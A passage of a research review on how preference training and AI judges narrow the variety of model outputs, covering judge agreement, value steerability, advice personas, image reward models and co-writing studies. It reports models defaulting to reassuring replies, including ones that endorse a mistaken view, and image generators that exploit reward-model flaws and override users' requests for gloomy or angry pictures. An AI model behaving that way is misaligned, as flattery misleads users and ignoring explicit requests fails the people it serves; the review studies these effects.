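On language and hallucinations, which Mukherjee and colleagues treat as subjective, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% as high. On task quality, which has requirements a rater can check, their agreement with people was 88% as high. We would expect this pattern if the judges share standards that only partly overlap with people's.

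Adding more judges brought the panel closer to people's ratings, but by less each time. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that on the two subjective measures, even an unlimited number of such judges would match people's ratings less well than one more person would. The gap was large in Bengali and almost zero in Telugu, so its size may depend on things other than taste, such as how well the models handle each language.

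They also found that the judges' scores were bunched more closely together than people's. Some bunching is reasonable, because a judge that can only partly predict a person's ratings makes the smallest errors by staying near the average. The judges' shared standards are more worrying for variety, because a developer who replaced one judge with another would get much the same verdicts.

Studies of academic writing found the same pattern. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares AI-written literature reviews, a Qwen judge and a DeepSeek judge agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every measure, including those where they matched experts poorly. The experts agreed with each other 86% of the time on overall usefulness, so the poor match wasn't simply because the question has no answer. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) examined scores for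 essays by graduate students writing in English as a second language. Models' scores agreed with each other more than with people's in nearly every comparison, although they were often within a point of the human score.

Judges also make the same mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 items with known answers and found ρ = 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the worth of ten open-weight judges at 3.5, and reports that model family, prompt style and training seed do not simply explain the shared errors. A panel of people would share some errors too,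 so these figures measure how much a panel adds rather than how unlike people its members are.

### Judges of stories

The evidence on creative writing is thinner and less consistent. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models and people judged human-written stories. For surprise, the rank correlation between their judgments was 0.01, so these models would be poor guides for training another model to write surprising stories. Agreement on seven other qualities was statistically significant but weak.

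*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) is much more favourable to judges. On 100 samples, its judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, while people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. On questions about variety, the judge did slightly better than individual people. But the judge had an easier target, because it was compared with the pooled human verdict, while each person was compared with another person. Pooling removes some of the individual quirks that make people hard to predict. In the Indian-language data, Mukherjee and colleagues found that pooling three raters raised the judges' correlation on task quality from 0.42 to 0.52, which would wrongly place them above the human level of 0.47.

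The same mismatch affects *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), in which people and a model judge scored short creative tasks. The paper reports that the judge agreed with the raters' consensus about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and it treats that level as a practical ceiling. The true ceiling is higher. On outreach messages, the three raters had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other. A fourth person who agreed with each of them equally well would have a correlation of about 0.39 with their average, so a judge whose correlation with that average was 0.28 would be doing worse than a typical person.

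These results do not show whether models judging fiction agree with one another more than they agree with readers. We have good evidence that models share standards for factual answers and academic prose, but can only reasonably suspect that they do for poems.

### Base models and tuned models as judges

Shared standards could come from preference training, but they could equally come from similar web text or SFT data. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) compared judges from successive training stages of two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, to test whether training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing.

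Each checkpoint wrote 200 very short stories, and the researchers measured how predictable these were to the other family's base model. SFT made OLMo 2's stories 9% less surprising per token and Zephyr's 25% less. DPO didn't make the stories any more predictable to the outside model, although the DPO stories were more predictable than the SFT ones to each family's own final model.

Each checkpoint then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions to give a verdict, so the researchers measured the probability each checkpoint gave to "A" or "B" as the better response, averaged over both display orders. They then estimated how much that probability changed with predictability, holding length fixed.

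SFT and DPO barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. By the best estimates, no fine-tuned checkpoint's preference exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point, although the data can't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. OLMo 2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, which suggests that pretraining alone can produce some preference for familiar text.

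This counts against a feedback loop in which preference training produces a judge that rewards ever more familiar writing, but it doesn't rule one out. The test used only ten story prompts and small models. Each pair also contained stories from two different training stages, so a preference for predictable writing could cancel out a preference for some other feature of the less trained models' stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make better pairs from a single model, but the less predictable stories too often stopped making sense.

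Training did make the judges more decisive, and it strengthened their preference for longer stories in most tests. It also made them unreliable when asked which text was "more creative". The base models chose a real story over the same words in random order 88% to 95% of the time. After SFT, OLMo 2 did so only 47% of the time, mostly choosing whichever text came first, and Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Every checkpoint passed the same test when asked which text was "better". A developer who used one of these small models to reward creativity might therefore end up rewarding incoherent text rather than bland writing.

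Comparisons between a base model and a finished chat model are harder to interpret, because post-training also teaches a model how to act as a judge, and any difference in taste is hard to separate from that new skill. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) made several such comparisons and drew no conclusion from them for this reason.

The same caution applies to *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. In the best result it highlights, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time on 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. *TASTE* kept only labels that the researchers were strongly confident in after discussing disagreements, so the gap isn't due to unusually contested pairs. It shows that the model's judgment differs from experts', but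 not that preference training caused the difference.

### Training a model toward one side

Judgment also includes opinions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of the American public. Later researchers cite it as early evidence that a model's default opinions match some groups better than others, and that telling the model to answer as a member of another group only partly corrects this. The paper studied models that had already been trained, so it couldn't show how training produced either limitation.

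Dierking and colleagues reproduced both limitations in controlled experiments. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers, from opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions: acceptance of hierarchy, individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, competitive achievement, long-term orientation and indulgence. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each end, for 12 runs per training setup. They reserved about half the questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

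They measured the model's default, steerability and recognition at each checkpoint. The default is how often the model picks the trained side when the prompt names no perspective. Steerability is the share of questions on which it follows both sides when told to, and recognition is the share on which it can match each answer to its side. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1.

| Checkpoint | Picks trained side by default | Steerability | Recognition |
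|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After SFT toward one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The model's default shifted first, and its steerability fell as training went on. The results were almost the same for work and family, topics that were not in its training data. So the model had learned to favour a value, such as individual choice, rather than particular answers.

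DPO on GPT-4.1 mini gives the clearest evidence that a model's default can narrow without a loss of steerability. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting. Steerability stayed above 80% with a KL coefficient of 2 but fell below 25% with a coefficient of 0.05. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so the coefficients here are converted.) A developer could therefore give a model a strong default that users can still override, if training keeps the model close enough to its starting point.

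For RLHF, Dierking and colleagues also varied how much the preference labels disagreed. They flipped the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the questions, much as if each label came from one person in a population where that share of people dissented. At the weakest KL penalty they tried, a coefficient of 0.001, the model chose the trained side 92% of the time with unanimous labels and 93% with a 75–25 split, so the minority's labels made no difference. With a 55–45 split, it chose that side 70% of the time.

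The theory predicts this amplification of the majority, but the reward models didn't quite fit its assumptions. Under Bradley–Terry, a 75–25 split should produce a gap of 1.1 points between the two sides' scores. After very short training, the fitted gaps were typically between 0.03 and 0.26. Gaps that small have little effect unless the KL penalty is weak, which helps explain why the trained side won only 57% of the time at a KL coefficient of 0.1, even with unanimous labels. For the 55–45 split, the typical gap was 0.01 or less, so the milder result partly reflects reward models that had barely learned which side had the majority.

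The RLHF figures are also less reliable than the others. The researchers compared the probabilities of the answer letters A and B, but after RLHF the models often put most of their probability on other outputs. At a coefficient of 0.1, the two letters together had only 13% of the probability.

### Unable or unwilling?

A model that doesn't argue for the other side might be refusing, or it might no longer be able to identify what that side would choose. Dierking and colleagues found that when steering failed, the model usually also failed to recognize the other side's choice on the same question. Only a small share of the steering failures looked like refusal.

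They then trained the one-sided Llama models only to recognize which answer expressed a given value. Steerability rose from near zero to 95%, though the training included no instructions to adopt a perspective. The models' default answers stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. Results varied across the 12 runs. In one, the default answers stayed on the trained side for only 35% of questions, and in another only 21% of the model's free-form answers were usable. The recognition and steering prompts are also worded alike, so training on one may have improved performance on the other without restoring any deeper understanding.

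A smaller experiment with opinion polls fits the explanation less well. The two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Before any training, Llama already gave the liberal answer to 82% of the held-out political questions. After SFT toward one group, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. If losing recognition made a model hard to steer, recognition should have fallen too.

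The multiple-choice results also exaggerate how much training reduced the model's ability to support a requested side. In a test where models answered in their own words, a model judge rated how far each answer supported the requested side, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Answers averaged 6.3 before training. After SFT, answers on the side opposed by training still averaged 5.1, although the same models almost never chose that side's option from a list. Someone who asked one of them to defend a flexible itinerary, for example, would usually get a defence, but a weaker one. All the training used multiple-choice questions, so the models probably learned, in part, which kind of option to pick.

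In free-form answers after RLHF, steerability declined with longer training but not with a weaker KL penalty. Models trained with the stronger penalty (a coefficient of 0.1) ended up less steerable than those trained with the weaker one (0.001). Dierking and colleagues' proposed general rule that more training pressure means less steerability therefore holds only for some kinds of pressure and some kinds of question.

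Dierking and colleagues acknowledge the largest limit of their experiments. They deliberately made the training signal one-sided, whereas ordinary post-training combines many goals and many kinds of request. The experiments therefore show what one-sided training can do to a model, but they don't measure how much of this has happened to the models people use. GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's post-training when the experiment began, and it followed either side well, so ordinary training had left it steerable on these questions. However, Dierking and colleagues also cite earlier work in which released chat models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks.

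### Reassurance as a default

A narrow default in advice could affect many ordinary users. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) collected 1,280 requests for advice from Reddit, each with a human reply the community had selected. They sorted replies into five approaches: comforting someone in a way that helps them think and choose, challenging them in a way that does the same, giving neutral, practical help, comforting them by endorsing a mistaken view, and criticising them without offering a way forward.

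The main model judge classified 46% of the human replies as constructive comfort, compared with between 91% and 99.8% of the replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The effective number of approaches, which would be 5 if all five were used equally, was 3.9 for people and between 1.0 and 1.5 for the models. The gap differed in size with other judges but stayed in the same direction. Some of the gap may arise because the models didn't see which forum a post came from, and forums differ in how blunt they are.

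The models' default reply here clearly differs from what people write and from what these communities select. It could still be the reply that most people find acceptable, because comforting replies seldom offend anyone.

To see where the default comes from, Kumar and colleagues tested the checkpoints of Olmo 3. Constructive comfort made up 27% of the base model's replies, 70% after SFT, 78% after DPO and 74% in the finished model. Most of the shift therefore came from SFT, and DPO added a smaller amount. SFT also caused most of the loss of variety in Karouzos and colleagues' tests. All three judges found that comfort became more common, but only one found that the overall variety of approaches fell. The base model is also a poor example of good variety, because its approach matched that of the human reply hardly more often than chance.

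Training on the human replies raised the finished model's effective number of approaches from 2.3 to between 4.1 and 4.4, about the human level, but it made the advice worse. Where the human reply had challenged someone constructively, 57% to 68% of the imitations were harsh and offered no way forward. In a blinded study, 178 experienced advice-givers placed each imitation model above the original in only about a quarter of the rankings, both for what the person would want to hear now and for what would help in the longer term.

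The imitations also differed in wording, tone and content, so those rankings don't show that raters dislike a challenging approach. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried to teach the approach separately from the words. They had a model reconstruct a rationale from each human reply, and the Olmo model then wrote its own advice guided by that rationale. Next, they trained Olmo to imitate whichever of its replies came closest to the human's approach. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with quality scores from a model judge that didn't see the human reply.

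In a second study, 159 raters expected the resulting model's advice to help more in the longer term than the original's, and liked it about equally on first reading. So people's immediate preferences didn't favor a return to constant reassurance once the challenge was well written. But the raters also saw more potential for harm in the new model's replies.

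## Image generators and the scoring of beauty

Developers also train image generators on preferences, using reward models that score pictures instead of text. Critics complain that the resulting generators make conventionally pretty pictures when the prompt doesn't specify a look. A more serious complaint is that they do this even when the user has asked for something ugly or gloomy.

### From choices between pictures to a score

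Image reward models, like text ones, learn from comparisons, but raters choose between two pictures made from the same prompt, such as "a goldfish in a bowl". *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent example. Its dataset has 1.17 million comparisons and includes real photographs as well as pictures from 16 generators. To qualify, raters had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Most of the new pairs were each judged by 9 to 19 raters. Under the guidelines, raters were to consider detail, artistry and aesthetics, not only how well a picture matched the text.

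The reward model, also called HPSv3, combines a Qwen model, which takes in the picture and the prompt, with a small network that turns the output into a score. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, except that each picture gets a mean score and a spread. The predicted chance of winning is averaged over both pictures' spreads, so a wide spread pulls it toward 50%. Ma and colleagues added the spread to cope with inconsistent or mistaken labels, so they treat disagreement between raters as noise around a single true score.

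HPSv3's developers also removed much of the disagreement before training. Of the pairs their own raters judged, they kept only those with more than 95% confidence in the majority's choice. In one of their examples, eight votes out of nine were enough. Suppose that is the rule, and that 70% of people prefer a bright goldfish picture to a dim one. About 20% of such pairs would pass, and the bright picture would win 99.8% of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model would learn to score the bright picture about 6.1 points higher, when a gap of 0.85 would match the 70% preference. About 40% of HPSv3's final training pairs came from other sources, such as the choices of Midjourney's customers, and did not go through this filter.

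HPSv3 does its intended job well. Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between its ranking of popular generators and people's. Many of the differences between those generators were easy to see, because they ranged from Stable Diffusion 2, released in 2022, to much newer models.

### Training a generator to score higher

Most current image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Developers can raise the pictures' reward scores in several ways. Reinforcement learning makes the steps that led to higher-scoring pictures more likely. Other methods calculate how small changes to a picture would change its score, then adjust the generator to raise it. With DPO, the generator trains on pairs made up of the pictures the reward model scored highest and lowest in a batch. Steering leaves the generator unchanged and searches for starting noise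 or prompt wording that produces a higher score.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how such training affects variety. It compared the open generator FLUX.1 dev with versions trained to score highly on HPSv2.1, a predecessor of HPSv3. The 3,200 prompts specified the kind of face, art style, layout or lighting.

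| Version of FLUX.1 dev | HPSv2.1 score | Sameness of faces (lower is better) | Range of styles | Range of layouts | Range of tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| Trained with DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Trained with Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Trained on a corrected score | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

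The two standard reinforcement learning methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, raised the score but cut the range of styles by 27% and 75%, respectively. Because the prompts named the style, the narrower range means the generators followed instructions less well. This is different from producing similar images when the prompt doesn't specify a style.

The last row shows that raising the score does not have to narrow the output. Chen and colleagues noticed that HPSv2.1 overrates smooth, glossy pictures, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers a glossy picture's score. They learned a more general correction, which shifts the reward model's numerical representation of the prompt, and trained the generator on the corrected score. The resulting generator's images were more varied than the original FLUX.1's on all four measures. Since the same team designed both the test and the correction,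 independent confirmation would help. Still, the comparison is good evidence that preference training can narrow a generator's output, and that flaws in a particular reward model can be the cause.

### Reward models with opposite tastes

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, found that two reward models, both trained on human choices, led to opposite styles of picture. They studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture. For each picture, a reward model picked the best and worst of 16 versions for DPO. Training with HPSv2 led to bright, vivid, detailed pictures, while training with PickScore led to dim, muted, simple ones. Reward models that captured a general human taste should roughly agree, so at least one of these two had learned something other than that taste. Shen and colleagues judged the styles by looking at samples and did not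 measure brightness or colour.

Which reward model worked better depended on the generator. BrushNet already made vivid pictures, and GPT-4 scored it 82.7 out of 100 after training with PickScore and 79.9 after training with HPSv2. FLUX.1 Fill made plainer pictures and did slightly better with HPSv2. Averaging the rankings of nine reward models worked well for both generators. Averaging can cancel tastes that differ between reward models, but it keeps any bias they share.

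### Asking for an ugly picture

Many reward models may share a bias against pictures that are ugly on purpose. In *Position*, first posted in December 2025, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that aligning generators to one standard of beauty overrides what users ask for. They had a language model alter 300 ordinary picture captions to include flaws that usually lose marks under rating guidelines, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a bleak mood. Each generator made one picture from each plain caption and one from its altered version.

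They then had reward models score both pictures against the altered caption. A large Qwen model, which agreed well with human ratings, supplied the correct answers. HPSv3 preferred the faithful picture 38% of the time, HPSv2.1 57% and PickScore 85%. BLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text but not on preferences, was right 97% of the time, so the captions weren't too hard for a fairly small model to understand. PickScore's result shows that training on human choices doesn't have to produce a scorer that penalizes ugliness as heavily as HPSv3 does. HPSv3's result is less surprising given that its raters had been told not to judge by the text alone.

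The generators showed a similar pattern. DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1 trained with DanceGRPO, failed about 64% of the time, meaning that the picture it made from the altered caption fitted that caption no better than the ordinary picture did. It failed significantly more often than FLUX.1. However, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore made prettier pictures than its starting model without failing significantly more often.

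A test with emotions isolates the effect better because only one word of the prompt changes. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral descriptions of people and asked for a happy, sad, angry or fearful face in each. BLIP scored how well each face showed the requested emotion.

| Generator | Happy | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
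| FLUX.1 Krea | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Nano Banana | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The extra preference training made DanceFlux better at generating happy faces and much worse at other emotions. Its reward model, HPSv2.1, belongs to a family that is also biased toward happy faces. When Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry and used prompts that called for anger, HPSv3, from the same family, scored the angry face higher only 19% of the time.

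They also tested 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or film grain. For each one, they generated a clean picture of the same subject from a caption that left out the effect. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even when the prompt asked for the effect.

The comparison with famous art is more striking but is weaker evidence. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scores 5.23 on HPSv3 and about 10,000 paintings average 5.86, while polished AI pictures often score 10 to 15. HPSv3 was trained on pairs of images that share a prompt, and adding the same number to every score for one prompt would leave all its predictions for those pairs unchanged. Its training therefore doesn't determine how a painting should score against a picture made for a different prompt.

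### Attractive faces

People can also mistake the attractiveness of a person pictured for the quality of the image. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces. Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Of those two, people tended to rank higher the one they found more attractive, even when asked only about image quality. The bias was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

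The researchers then edited 40 features of 100 faces, one at a time, and scored the results with five preference-trained reward models. In four of the five, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.49 to 0.68. For the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was only 0.30, possibly because its raters had been asked to consider fidelity, harmlessness and the match with the text.

Those correlations overstate the effect in ordinary use, because editing a single face changes little besides its attractiveness. Across 50,000 faces from five generators, the correlations for the four most affected reward models ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, so attractiveness accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in scores, and usually much less.

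To estimate the effect on leaderboards, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate a contest scored with Elo ratings, a chess rating system that leaderboards commonly use. When the generated faces were more attractive than the real ones, they finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, though the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. The researchers chose the pairs to show what could happen, so 124 points is not an estimate of the distortion in any existing leaderboard. Real leaderboards also include many prompts without faces.

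Steering had a much larger effect on the pictures themselves. The researchers gave a generator called PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the score from the reward model HPSv2.1. A separate model's estimate of the faces' attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input, so its score should have fallen as the faces became more attractive. In a related test with three prompts, 61 of 300 faces changed from male to female and 3 changed from female to male. Most faces stayed in the same age group, but nearly all those that changed looked younger.

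Individual raters already had this bias, so averaging did not create it. Careful instructions reduced it, as did a simple correction that subtracts the part of the score that attractiveness predicts. For faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction cut HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09.

### PAMELA: predicting one person's ratings

Even with perfectly chosen raters, a reward model would still give each picture one score for everybody. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (April 2026), Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues tried to predict individual ratings instead. Their dataset, PAMELA, has about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 pictures by some 200 people. Two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana, made the pictures, which include art, fashion, food, architecture and film-like scenes. Fifteen people rated each picture on a slider from bad to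 excellent, and each person rated 365 pictures on average.

The predictor uses one existing model to turn the picture and prompt into numbers, and another to do the same for a written profile of the user (including age, gender and experience with art) and a description of the picture's content and style. It also learns a separate set of numbers for each user, to capture tastes the profile doesn't explain. A small network combines all of these into a predicted rating. The training data includes the PAMELA ratings and two older collections of individual ratings, one of artworks and one of photographs.

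A new user has no learned numbers yet, so she first rates 15 pictures. The predictor averages the numerical representations of those pictures, giving more weight to the ones she rated higher. It then finds the five training users with the most similar averages and blends their learned numbers, giving the closest matches the most weight.

On new users, the predictor picked the picture a person had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. The gain is small, and personalization may not explain all of it, because the predictor had trained on ratings from the same project, made with the same slider, and HPSv3 had not. Many errors involved pictures with nearly equal ratings, and accuracy rose to almost 80% when the researchers excluded close pairs.

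The hardest cases were pairs that different users ranked in opposite orders. A model that gives an image the same score for every user can do no better than chance when users are evenly split on a pair. PAMELA's predictor was right 61% of the time for users it had trained on, but only 55% for new ones. A model can therefore be calibrated to one person with hundreds of their ratings, but calibration is still poor with 15.

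### Is the "AI look" anyone's taste?

Maerten and colleagues also used the PAMELA predictor to steer an image generator. In each of up to five rounds, a language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, Flux 2 generated an image from each, and the highest-scoring variation became the starting point for the next round. They did the same with HPSv3 and with Q-Align, another model that gives each picture one quality score for all viewers. In their examples, HPSv3 and Q-Align pushed pictures toward the oversaturated, generic style that people call the "AI look", while PAMELA changed features such as lighting and camera angle.

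They then ran 7,650 blind comparisons covering 18 prompts and six users from the training data. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported ratings.

| Picture | Elo rating | Expected wins against the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized with PAMELA for the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| Optimized with PAMELA for someone else | 1038 | 53% |
| Original, not optimized | 1016 | – |
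| Optimized with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Optimized with Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

People preferred the original picture to one optimized with either general-purpose score. This is some of the best evidence that preference optimization doesn't simply give the public what it likes. The result is consistent with HPSv3's 0.94 correlation with human rankings of generators, because a score can rank ordinary pictures well and still have errors that an optimizer finds when it searches for the highest score. Ma and colleagues' own study of steered pictures would not have revealed this problem, because it compared pictures optimized with different reward models and included no unoptimized ones.

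Maerten and colleagues go further and claim that consensus reward models reflect the groups that dominate their rater pools rather than the average person. Nearly 89% of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40, and steering pictures with PAMELA's profiles of younger users made the colours more saturated. This is suggestive, but the saturation came from the predictor's estimate of young people's taste, and the researchers didn't ask younger and older people to compare the resulting pictures. Over-optimization would explain the result equally well, because raters of any age might choose the slightly more colourful of two ordinary pictures and still dislike the extreme that an optimizer reaches by following that preference.

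About a quarter of PAMELA's advantage in the table comes from personalization. Pictures optimized for the viewer rated 106 points above those optimized with HPSv3, while pictures optimized for somebody else rated 79 points above them. The remaining three-quarters of the improvement may have come from better training data or from a score that is harder to exploit. The study had only six users, so these proportions could easily change in a larger one.

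### Pleasing defaults and ignored requests

One objection is that most people want attractive pictures, so a generator should make them by default. Guo and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a system may reasonably favour general preferences when the user hasn't specified otherwise. We don't know how often people ask for deliberately ugly pictures. A language model wrote the altered captions in their main test, so the 64% failure rate on those captions could mean that very few users are disappointed.

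The reply works for a request such as "a goldfish in a bowl", but not for "an angry face", where the user has said what she wants. It also depends on a trade-off between pleasing people and following unusual requests, and results from the better generators suggest that this trade-off needn't be large. Guo and colleagues found that Nano Banana followed requests for ugly and gloomy pictures best and also made good conventional ones. FLUX.1 Krea followed those requests better than the other FLUX models they tested, even though it too had preference training. Its developers started from a rawer version of FLUX and trained it toward their own team's taste. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the company's release announcement, it still matched closed models in tests of human preference. These two models show that a generator can do both, but they differ from DanceFlux in several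 ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training made the difference.

Even a good default leaves some users with pictures they don't like. The Krea team blames averaging, which they say produces compromises that satisfy nobody. The evidence on images points at least as strongly to faults that have little to do with averaging, such as rating instructions that favour pretty faces, filters that discard disagreement, and optimizers that exploit a score's mistakes. Developers can fix these without knowing anything about individual users. But if one person wants a dim goldfish and another wants a bright one, no single score can serve both, and the generator needs information about which of them is asking.

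## Studies of people who write with models

People who write with a chat assistant can reject its suggestions, edit them and add their own ideas, so their writing may stay varied even if the model's output is not. Co-writing experiments measure how much using a model reduces the variety in people's writing. Most of them can't test whether preference training is the cause, because they compare people who use a fully trained model with people who use none.

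### Co-writing with a base model

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports an early experiment that did include a base model. The researchers hired 38 people with writing or copyediting experience to write short essays on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with OpenAI's base model davinci and one with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. On request, the model suggested five ways to continue the text, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. The experiment produced 100 essays per condition.

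| Condition | Text written by the model | Similarity between essays | Distinct key points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 0.154 | 94% |
| Base model | 36% | 0.158 | 93% |
| Tuned model | 32% | 0.166 | 88% |

Another OpenAI model summarised each essay as a list of key points. The similarity column measures how much the lists for essays on the same topic overlap in wording. The last column is the share of key points left after merging near-duplicates.

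The difference probably comes from the suggestions themselves. The tuned model's five suggestions overlapped with one another nearly twice as much as the base model's, while the passages that writers typed themselves repeated common phrases no more often with a model than without one. Heavier use of the tuned model doesn't explain the difference, because the writers accepted about 70% of suggestions from each model. The comparison is also fair to the base model, because base models are best at continuing text.

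The effect is small. Essays written with the tuned model were 8% more similar to one another than essays written alone. The significance test for similarity treats the essays as independent, although essays on the same topic are compared with one another and many writers contributed several. A different test, on the number of distinct key points, also found significantly less variety with the tuned model.

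The result is good evidence that post-training can make people's writing less varied, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the preference stage. OpenAI's tuned model had also been through SFT, which caused most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3. Repeating the experiment with Olmo 3's checkpoints from just before and just after DPO would test the preference stage directly.

### Better stories that resemble each other

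The best-known experiment of this kind is by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence adventure stories for young readers. Some had no help, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories.

Writers who could request five ideas from a model produced stories that readers rated 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories written without help. Usefulness meant suitability for the audience and potential as a published book. People who did poorly on a separate creativity test gained the most, and those who did best hardly gained. But the stories in both groups with access to ideas were more alike than those written without help. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social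 dilemma, since each writer benefits from using the model while the stories as a whole become less varied.

The stories' similarity scores rose by 0.9 points on a 100-point scale with one AI idea and by 0.7 points with five. Doshi and Hauser describe these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among stories written without AI. That range depends on the two most extreme stories, so the percentages are hard to interpret.

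Their design also made convergence more likely. The writers couldn't talk to GPT-4 or change the request, and every idea for a given setting came from the same prompt. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extends the experiment with 300 plots from 10 personas. It attributes the apparent trade-off between creativity and diversity to design choices like these.

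Any shared source of ideas, human or model, could make stories more alike. If one novelist had supplied plots to all the writers, their stories would probably have converged too. To show that the model's narrow range of ideas caused the similarity, researchers would need to compare the model with a single human adviser, or vary how many models people use.

In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) had participants write very short stories or propose explanations for strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one. In the paper's printed examples, people suggested an artist erasing the stars, a huge cloud and energy-hungry aliens, while all three of the model's answers involved dark matter or something like it. Variety fell most when people copied the model's answer, and less when they edited the model's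 draft or had the model finish theirs. Closer interaction and a mixture of models and personas also reduced the loss of variety, so part of the convergence comes from everyone using the same source.

Nguyen and colleagues also show how the loss depends on the share of people who use the model, x. If variety is the average difference between two randomly chosen texts, then

D(x) = (1 − x)² · D_H + x² · D_A + 2x(1 − x) · D_HA

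Here D_H is the average difference between two unaided texts, D_A between two assisted texts, and D_HA between one of each. Suppose D_H is 1, D_A is 0.6 and D_HA is 1.1, because assisted texts are unlike unaided ones. Variety is then 1.01 when a tenth of people use the model, 0.95 when half do and 0.6 when everyone does. The first users of a distinctive model can therefore make a collection slightly more varied, even if their texts closely resemble each other. In the experiments, variety generally fell as adoption rose.

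People's motives matter too. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) let people use GPT-5 mini freely in two randomized trials. In one, 200 people wrote stories, and in the other, 400 wrote pitches for a camera. Most participants asked for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". The participants' edits recovered much of the lost variety.

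Half the participants could earn a bonus for originality, and the other half for technical quality. Among those using the model, the originality bonus led to more varied pitches. Stories also varied more, but the difference was not statistically significant. People working for the originality bonus kept less of the model's text word for word, and much of the extra variety seems to have come from their own edits rather than better prompts. Assisted texts were still more alike than unaided ones on most measures. People more familiar with AI relied on it more and wrote more similar texts.

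### The average effect across studies

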